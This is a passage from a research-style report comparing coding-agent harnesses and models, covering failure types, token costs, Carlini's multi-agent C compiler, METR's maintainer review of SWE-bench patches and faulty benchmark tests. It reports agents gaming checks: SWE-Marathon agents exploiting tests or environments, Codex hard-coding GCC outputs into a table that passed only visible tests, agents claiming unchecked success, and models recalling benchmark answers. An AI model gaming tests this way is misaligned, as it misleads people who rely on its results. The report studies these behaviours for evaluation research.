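### Loops and exhausted budgets

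Zhao's team sorted the 1,100 failed runs into five types. The reviewers worked down the list and gave each run the first label that fitted:

| Type of failure | What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange breakdown | Communication between model and harness, or the environment, broke down and did not recover | 7.5% |
| Loop or exhausted budget | The agent stalled, repeated useless actions or reached a limit before finishing | 35.1% |
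| Wrong location | The patch changed none of the files that the real fix changed | 11.7% |
| Insufficient validation | The agent claimed success without adequate checks, or despite contrary results | 12.8% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | The agent edited a relevant file, but the patch failed the tests | 32.9% |

Two Claude models reviewed the runs and agreed on 784 of them. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two, settled the rest in a fresh session. The reviewers' kappa was 0.60, well below the 0.83 that human annotators reached on causes in the Terminal-Bench study. The labels are probably most reliable where the difference is easy to observe, such as whether a run hit a limit or submitted a patch.

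Loops and exhausted budgets account for 57% of Qwen's failures overall, but the share varies widely by harness. It is 95% in SWE-agent, 64% in AutoCodeRover, 51% in OpenCode and 32% in OpenHands. The other two models have much lower shares in SWE-agent, at 35% for GLM and 25% for Devstral. Devstral's loops are concentrated in Mini-SWE-Agent, where they account for 50% of failures, compared with 7% in OpenHands.

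Devstral lost about 39 tasks to loops or limits in Mini-SWE-Agent and about 3 in OpenHands, a difference slightly larger than the 32-task gap in its successes. Qwen lost about 74 tasks this way in SWE-agent and about 12 in OpenHands, but it solved only 41 more tasks in OpenHands because it had about 21 more failures of other types there. Preventing a loop gives the agent a chance to finish, but some of the finished patches will still be wrong.

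The category includes both agents that were going in circles and agents that were making progress when they ran out of budget. Zhao's team allowed every run the same 262,144 output tokens, but each harness also had its own limits on steps or time. The team changed some of these limits during the experiment because certain runs took too long, and the resulting limits were not equally strict. A stricter limit could therefore have caused some of the extra failures in a given harness.

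A harness can try to interrupt a loop. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness, using the same model and a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The first version kept the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The first solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72. Because the second version made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from interrupting loops.

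Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, concluded instead that each harness has its own pattern of failures, whatever the model. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks. With both models, Goose agents most often failed by stopping without declaring the task finished. OpenHands agents more often declared success wrongly or ran out of turns, and OpenCode agents often ran out of time.

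Some of this pattern comes from how each harness ends a run. OpenCode had no turn limit, so its runs could not fail by exceeding one. A run could be labelled a false success only if the agent explicitly signalled that it had finished, and no run in Goose or OpenCode received that label. If those harnesses stop when the model makes no more tool calls, a confident but wrong final message would count as giving up. The labels are weak evidence for Vats and Golev's conclusion that users can trust OpenCode's reports of success.

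*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded separately whether each of 52,168 trajectories ended properly and whether it solved the task. It found that the two measures can favour different harnesses for the same model, so it is useful to record both.

### What a solved task costs

An agent that loops for hours uses tokens without solving anything, so both Zhao's team and Vats and Golev calculated

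tokens per solved task = tokens used in all runs, including failures / number of tasks solved.

These are Zhao's figures, in millions of tokens:

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 26.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| OpenHands | 15.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 9.5 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| SWE-agent | 87.8 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| AutoCodeRover | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
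| Agentless | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Qwen used 5.6 times as many tokens per solved task in SWE-agent as in OpenHands. In SWE-agent, Qwen used about twice as many tokens per run and solved only about a third as many tasks, so the low success rate contributed more to the difference than the longer runs did. Agentless uses very few tokens because it typically calls the model only four times, but it leaves most tasks unsolved.

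Small models can use more tokens per solved task than larger ones. From published leaderboard runs on the same 100 tasks, Zhao's team estimated that GPT-5 in OpenHands used about 1.0 million tokens per solved task and Claude 4 Sonnet about 2.8 million. Thirteen of the 18 small-model pairings used more per solved task than either, and solved fewer tasks. Using more tokens doesn't always cost more, because a token from a small model running on a team's own hardware may cost much less, and prompt caching makes repeated history cheap to process.

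Vats and Golev's most quoted result is a 40-fold difference in token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1,147,740, although their pass rates were 48% and 50%. The three harnesses' pass rates differed by two points with Qwen and eight with MiniMax, and chance could explain most of these differences.

The 40-fold figure is hard to believe. Goose's average run had about 18 turns, which works out at

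28,142 × 0.48 / 18 ≈ 750 tokens per turn.

A harness that sends the whole conversation at every step could hardly use so few tokens. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that even the tiny Mini-SWE-Agent used about 1,400 tokens in its first call, before the agent had done anything. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a different kind of field, which gives only a total. They consider the comparison sound because it uses totals throughout, but Goose's total probably leaves out most of the repeated history. The counts for the other two harnesses are more comparable. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands, and with MiniMax it used 1.8 times as many.

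Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices, accounting for caching. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of three harnesses cost only 14% more per solved task than the cheapest. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, while Mini-SWE-Agent sends about 800. But a small harness isn't always cheaper to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mini-SWE-Agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

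### Why long runs seem to cause failure

A long run is not a reliable sign that an agent is failing, although studies have repeatedly found that failed runs are longer than successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows why, using 9,374 trajectories from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The trajectories came from 19 agents that combined eight harnesses with 14 models, and nearly every agent had attempted all 500 tasks.

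For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, where it failed more often, so its failed runs would be longer even if extra steps did no harm.

Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The relationship reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

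This comparison removes the effect of task difficulty, but its successes and failures come from different agents. Strong agents may succeed for other reasons and also happen to work longer. Neither comparison shows what would happen if one agent spent more time on one task. Experiments with step limits test this more directly, and in *CodeTracer*'s runs agents gained little from higher limits.

How agents used their steps correlated more strongly with success than how many they took. Agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of the run on tests and other checks also tended to solve more (0.50).

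In one task, a single-line fix would have stopped the web framework Django from losing decimal precision. Working in SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

Each agent's habits barely changed with the size of the fix a task required. However, the correlations compare only 19 agents, and those with stronger models tended to read first and check more, so forcing a weak model to wait before editing might not help it. An agent called Trae was an exception, solving 78.5% of the tasks with ByteDance's Doubao model while spending 0.1% of its steps on checks. Park's later data from Terminal-Bench 3.0 also showed no link between running checks and success.

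### The case for the model

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters much more than the harness. In SWE-agent, success ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of 51.5 points. Changing the harness had a smaller effect, which seemed to shrink as models improved. The gap between harnesses was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

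That trend is less regular than it looks. The first two figures compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, but the last compares OpenHands with an agent from the company Sonar. A third harness in the same data, from the company EPAM, solved 76.8% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet. Including it raises the Claude 4 Sonnet gap from 3.8 points to 10.2. The entries came from separate leaderboard submissions, with one run per task.

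The tasks that no agent solved are better evidence of the model's importance. Twelve of these 55 tasks needed changes to no more than ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in ten of them they misjudged where in the program's design to make the fix, or how far it should reach.

For example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-resolution screens. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the figure. The correct fix changed three lines in the code that saves figures. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files that deal with displays. None of the eight harnesses prevented these failures, although a note about the program's design might have.

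### Why the studies disagree

How much models and harnesses seem to matter depends on how much the ones being compared differ. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared models from several generations, whereas Zhao compared three small, recent models in six deliberately varied harnesses. *How good is your harness?*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, found that choosing the best harness improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as choosing the best model.

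*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants built from 18 models and five harnesses on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Changing the model mattered far more than changing the harness across all 18 models, but the harness mattered slightly more among the five best. Because these were everyday tasks, the exact numbers may not carry over to coding.

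| Comparison | Spread across models, same harness | Spread across harnesses, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Mehtiyev and Assunção, SWE-agent and OpenHands | 31.5–51.5 points | 3.8–19.4 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, all six harnesses | 9–35 | 28–44 |
| Zhao and colleagues, OpenCode, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent only | 17–35 | 6–32 |
| Vats and Golev | 4–10 | 2–8 |
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models (medians) | 47.9 | 8.3 |
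| Koc and colleagues, best five models (medians) | 7.9 | 9.6 |

Restricting Zhao's comparison to OpenCode, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent removes much of the disagreement. The gap between harnesses is then 6 points for Qwen, 9 for GLM and 32 for Devstral, so Qwen and GLM look much like the models in Vats and Golev's study. The scores that Qwen's makers reported for Qwen3-Coder-Next in three harnesses on the full benchmark also differed by less than a point.

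Because each pairing ran only once per task, some of the remaining differences are chance. Liu and Han found that simply rerunning an unchanged agent on hard tasks typically changed about 13% of the outcomes. At that rate, the difference between two runs of 100 tasks has a standard error of

√(0.13 / 100) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

Qwen's 6-point gap could easily be chance, especially as it is the largest of three differences. GLM's 9-point gap is borderline. Devstral's 32-point gap is far too large to be chance, so the same harnesses can have a large effect on one model and none on another.

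### Frontier models in late 2026

Newer comparisons don't settle whether small models are unusually sensitive to their harness. Liu and Han ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode. They cut off internet access because in earlier runs the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of cases. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed, while changing the model altered 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in Mini-SWE-Agent and 38 in OpenCode.

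There were exceptions among the smaller models. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Some of its replies hit the output limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

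Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger effects with frontier models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | 28.6% |
| The model maker's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | not tested |

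Claude beat GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in Pi. Neither model did best in its maker's own harness. GPT cost $4.66 per task in Pi, compared with $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. These scores again come from one run per task, but Claude's 27-point difference between harnesses is unlikely to be chance.

The choice of tasks probably explains some of the contrast with Liu and Han. Opus 5.5 solves about 95% of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, which leaves little room for a harness to make a difference. The long tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 have many more points at which a harness fault can stop the work.

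Li's team found several such faults in the trajectories. For example, Pi sets no default time limit on shell commands. On Terminal-Bench 4 and another terminal benchmark, 34 Pi runs hung on a final command that never returned, so the agent received no feedback. GPT-6 Astra avoided much of this risk by setting its own time limits on most commands.

OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This safeguard stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. In one task, Kimi finished its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

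## A C compiler written by parallel agents: building the missing feedback

Better feedback might have saved many of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench, but someone has to build it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published on 5 February 2026, describes a project in which Carlini, a researcher there, spent most of his effort building feedback for agents. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work with very little supervision to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions.

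### What the agents built

The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, and it cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The model took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), an outside analysis, counted 106,000 lines in 351 files.

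The compiler could build a version of Linux 6.9 that starts on three processor families. It could also compile the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" for GCC, the established C compiler that Carlini wanted it to be compatible with.

The compiler still couldn't replace GCC. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. It also failed to produce usable 16-bit code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Linux limits that code to 32 KB, and the compiler's version was more than 60 KB, so the agents called GCC for this stage. The feedback on this problem was clear, and Carlini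 tried hard to solve it, so it was probably a model failure.

Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini doesn't say whether those models had equally good tests, so some of the improvement may have come from his own work.

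### Sixteen agents and one codebase

Carlini ran Claude Code inside a script that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each agent had its own isolated container and could run commands without approval. One agent accidentally shut down every copy of the shell, including the one running the script that restarted its sessions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, then merged its changes into a shared Git repository.

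The agents had no manager and no direct way to communicate. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished a task, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found the model could resolve them.

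Most agents chose whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. Carlini gave a few others special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster and criticising its design. This arrangement worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source project.

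### Running the tests on every change

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Suppose an agent changes how the compiler handles unsigned numbers, and the change breaks division elsewhere. The agent's new test passes, so the agent uploads the work and its session ends. Another agent may run into the division bug days later, in a fresh session, after many other changes.

To address this, Carlini set up continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every change. He also enforced the results more strictly, so that agents couldn't add work that broke existing code. An agent then saw a failure while the change that caused it was still in its context, and knew which change to suspect.

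He gives no count of broken features before and after, so the size of the benefit is unknown. When he later tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke old functionality. Automatic tests can block such changes, but the model still has to find ones that work. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

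### Using GCC to divide up the Linux kernel

The agents got stuck on the kernel, the core of Linux. Unlike a test suite, which gives hundreds of separate results, a kernel either works or doesn't. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. The system for claiming tasks couldn't help because there was only one task to claim.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle, a trusted source of right answers. A compiler translates a kernel's C files one at a time, and a linker then joins the results. Files translated by two different compilers can work in the same kernel if both compilers follow the same conventions. Carlini's new test script made use of this:

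1. It picked most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC. The agents' compiler handled the rest.
2. It joined all the files and tested the kernel.
3. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly, and the fault lay in some other file.
4. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of the suspect files with GCC and tested again. A kernel that now worked pointed to the files that had just changed compiler.
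5. Further rounds narrowed down the suspects.

If one of 64 files is faulty and each test rules out half of those remaining, six tests will find it, since 2⁶ = 64. Because the script chose files at random, the agents worked on different bugs in different files and could make progress in parallel again.

Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and disappeared if GCC compiled either one. This could happen, for example, if a function in each file used too much of the kernel's limited stack memory, but the stack ran out only when one function called the other. To find such pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed to cause the failure are left.

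The agents had feedback even before Carlini brought in GCC, because they could tell that the kernel didn't work. But that single failure didn't show them where the fault was or how to divide the work.

### Test output for a model to read

Carlini had to keep reminding himself that he was writing the tests for Claude and not for himself. Each session started with an empty context, so he told the agents to keep notes on the project's progress for later sessions. To save context, he recommends printing a few lines of test output at most and saving the details in a log file. Each error should be on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so that a search for that word finds both. The tests should also calculate any totals in advance. Output in this style might look like this:

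```
1,988 of 2,000 tests passed (1,991 before this change)
ERROR unsigned_div.c: expected -7, got 4294967289
Full log: logs/run_0412.txt
```

Claude also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if nothing stopped it. Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could recognise a new failure as something that had just broken. Different agents had different samples. If 16 agents each run an independent 10%, together they cover

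1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

of the tests, so the project still needs full runs from time to time.

John Regehr, a computer scientist whose group makes tools for testing compilers, gives similar advice in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026). He finds that agents stop slow tools too early and wait for tools that will never finish. A compiler warning is more useful to them if it gives the column as well as the line, and a tool that fails to verify some code should return a short counterexample. He recommends starting a long run only after the agent has used the tools successfully several times in a row. Neither he nor Carlini measured how much these details help.

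### What outsiders found

A human-written note on the project's page, *Claude's C Compiler*, advises against using the code because nobody has validated it. Others soon tested it, and *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that it compiled every C file in the Linux kernel, but linking failed because of incorrect entries in the compiled files. Carlini had warned that the assembler and linker were buggy. SQLite compiled with it gave correct results but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than when compiled with GCC. The article attributes the slowdown mainly to the compiler keeping too many values in memory instead of in the processor's registers, but that alone could hardly explain a 158,000-fold difference.

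Regehr's group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. In an early test, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. One bug involved unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. C requires −8 to become 4,294,967,288 in 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, but the compiler could treat it as an ordinary −8.

In March, Regehr (2026) reduced the failing programs to a few lines each and had Codex fix the bugs, with GCC and LLVM (another widely used compiler system) as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more tests with each tool produced no failures. When n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.0015%. This bound applies only to the parts of C the tools cover, and Regehr expects more bugs elsewhere. He later put the number of easily found mistranslation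 bugs at 34, and argues that the compiler wouldn't have had them if the agents had used both tools from the start.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that the compiler passed 97.8% of 46 tests of individual features but only 83.3% of 299 further tests. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. GCC's torture tests check only valid programs, so the agents got no feedback when the compiler accepted invalid ones. *SpecBench* calls the difference "reward hacking", meaning that the agents did well on the tests without meeting the tests' purpose. "Missing feedback" is a fairer description, because these results don't show that the agents deliberately exploited the tests.

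The compiler's slow output may have a similar explanation. Carlini had made one agent responsible for producing efficient code, but Regehr found that the compiler's optimisation steps seemed to make very little difference. Regehr thinks it would have helped to count the instructions a compiled program executes and compare that with the count when GCC compiles the same program, though he calls this pure speculation.

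In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, calls the project real progress and compares the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He thinks some of the design choices were aimed at passing tests and doubts that the compiler will work well beyond them. Regehr's results count against the strongest form of this objection. He had thought the design might be too specialised to repair, but 11 fixes were enough for the programs his tools generate.

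Lattner also found nothing new in the design and said that code from GCC and LLVM was clearly in the model's training data. Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. Critics replied that some of the code closely resembled existing files.

### A smaller project with one agent

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a later project in which a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system, then the compiler, assembler and linker to build it. The operating system took 35 minutes, and the tools took 6.2 hours of agent activity. The compiler has about 3,100 lines and handles only a simplified form of C, so this was a much easier task than Carlini's. But the agent also wrote its own tests, and half of Monperrus's 28 prompts were brief go-aheads such as "proceed".

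The agent used three kinds of oracle:

| Kind | What it checks | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | The result matches a known answer | Someone who knows the answer | Text the system prints after a typed command |
| Differential | Two programs give the same result | A reference program | The new linker's output against an existing tool's |
| Fixed point | A program applied to itself gives an unchanged result | Neither of these | Two successive self-compiled versions of the compiler are identical |

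Of the 113 defects found in the system, 45 produced no error message. For example, the compiler confused the backspace character with the letter b, so typing `build` displayed "uild". A test caught the mistake by starting the whole system and comparing its output with the expected text. The fixed-point check can miss this sort of bug, because a compiler can reproduce itself exactly and still mistranslate kinds of code that its own source doesn't contain.

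The tests also had defects. One kept passing because the code wrote and read its data with the same wrong formula, so the errors cancelled out. Some of the agent's improvised checks printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed, which misled its diagnosis. Monperrus recommends treating a missing verdict as a failure and first trying each test on a system known to work. This was one run with one model, so it doesn't show how often an agent can build such good feedback for itself.

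### How common these conditions are

Carlini's agents had a language with a precise specification, large existing test suites and a reference compiler that could handle almost any C program. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark recreates these conditions. Agents rebuild a program without its source code, using the existing program, its documentation and sample tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2–17 weeks. Models may have seen the original code in training, although they succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorised. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, in early results, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed the most complex tasks.

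Even with these conditions, agents often fail. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large tasks, including writing a C compiler that had to match GCC on 896 tests. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness, some with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, succeeded in more than 30% of its runs across all the tasks. The agents had at most ten hours per task, compared with Carlini's two weeks. In 13.8% of runs, they tried to exploit the tests or the environment.

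A reference program can help an agent cheat. On SpecBench's compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it compared attempts only on the visible tests. MirrorCode guards against this by hiding about a third of its tests on average.

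Developers are in a similar position when they translate a program into another language or replace an old system, because they can use the old version as the oracle. New features rarely have an oracle because, as Lattner points out, there is no test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet. Many of the pull requests in the ETH Zurich experiment lacked even usable tests.

Some qualities are hard to test automatically even when the correct output is known. Regehr's examples include architecture, needless complexity and many aspects of security. He cites JustHTML, an HTML parser that an agent wrote using a large existing test suite. The agent produced a poor architecture, and the developer had to guide it through a redesign.

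## Patches that pass the tests and would still be rejected

In an open-source project, the maintainers have to judge the qualities that tests miss when they decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work.

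### How the maintainers judged the patches

The four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 agent patches. GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Sonnet 4.5, wrote the patches using the same harness. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The tasks are small, with human fixes that change about 17 lines on average.

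METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, and asked them to apply their usual standards. The one concession to the agents was that the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests.

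Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, and they may disagree about style. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore calculated

corrected merge score = share of tasks with a patch the maintainers would merge / 0.68,

so an agent with a raw score of 34% gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores need no such correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

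On average, agents' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their raw merge scores and 24.2 points higher than their corrected ones. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 58% |
| The maintainers would merge it | 23% |
| The maintainers would merge it, after the correction | 33% |

The correction is uncertain because the 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches. Its standard error is nearly seven points, which METR's error margins do not include. The corrected gap would be about 16 points if the true acceptance rate were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, whose strictness could explain part of that difference.

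Fussiness over small details can't explain the whole gap, though. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch that reached 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

### What the maintainers objected to

The main reasons the maintainers gave for rejecting a patch were that it didn't properly fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

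The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests, but the share maintainers would merge hardly rose because more patches fell short on code quality alone. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models in that respect.

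METR suspects that merge scores are rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls the evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the best models of their time are included.

### How a patch can pass and still be wrong

Each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should continue to pass. The agent receives the problem description and the code, but neither set of tests. A patch that passes both sets gives the right results in the cases they cover, but it may still fail in other cases, duplicate a function the project already has, or be hard to read.

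An invented example shows how this happens. Users of the login program complain that they can't log in if they type their email address with a capital letter. The program looks up accounts like this:

```
accounts.find(a => a.email === email)
```

The agent converts whatever the user types to lower case:

```
accounts.find(a => a.email === email.toLowerCase())
```

The new test creates an account for `ana@example.com`, logs in as `Ana@example.com`, and passes. All the older tests pass too, because every test account has a lower-case address. But the live database has some old accounts with capitals in their addresses, such as `Ben@example.com`. Before the patch, Ben could log in by typing his address as he had registered it. The patched program turns anything he types into lower case and compares it with the stored address, which has a capital B, so he can't log in at all.

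The project also has a function, `sameEmail`, that ignores capitals and stray spaces, and the registration and password-reset pages already use it. A maintainer who knew this would ask for:

```
accounts.find(a => sameEmail(a.email, email))
```

This version lets both Ana and Ben in. It also lets developers change the rules for comparing addresses later by editing only one place.

The agent had no reason to look further because all the feedback it received was positive. Under the repair test, Ben's lockout is a feedback failure, because a test with an old account would have exposed it. The duplicated rule is harder to catch with a test, since the program can behave correctly with or without the duplication. Either a line about `sameEmail` in AGENTS.md or a comment from a reviewer might have prevented it.

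The same bias may begin in training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined. A model rewarded mostly for passing tests would have had less practice at writing patches that a maintainer would accept.

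### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

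| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of a program's variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails because the tests can't import `get_annotation`. In another task, the original developers had fixed three faults in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but not the other two.

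The percentages amount to 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

Some models pass the faulty tests anyway, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce human fixes or exact details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a developer's comment word for word.

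These results complicate the assumption in METR's study that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found only one task in which the tests had rejected valid work. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests, while METR's sample of patches was small and not random. Adjusting for the one error METR found barely changes its results.

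Faulty tests matter more in comparisons that focus on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks and the 55 that no agent solved in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data may include some unfair ones, where neither the model nor the harness is at fault for a failure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests checked too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. In the same audit, engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. Such tests would let through patches like those in METR's study that didn't fix the problem.

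### Work that no test can grade

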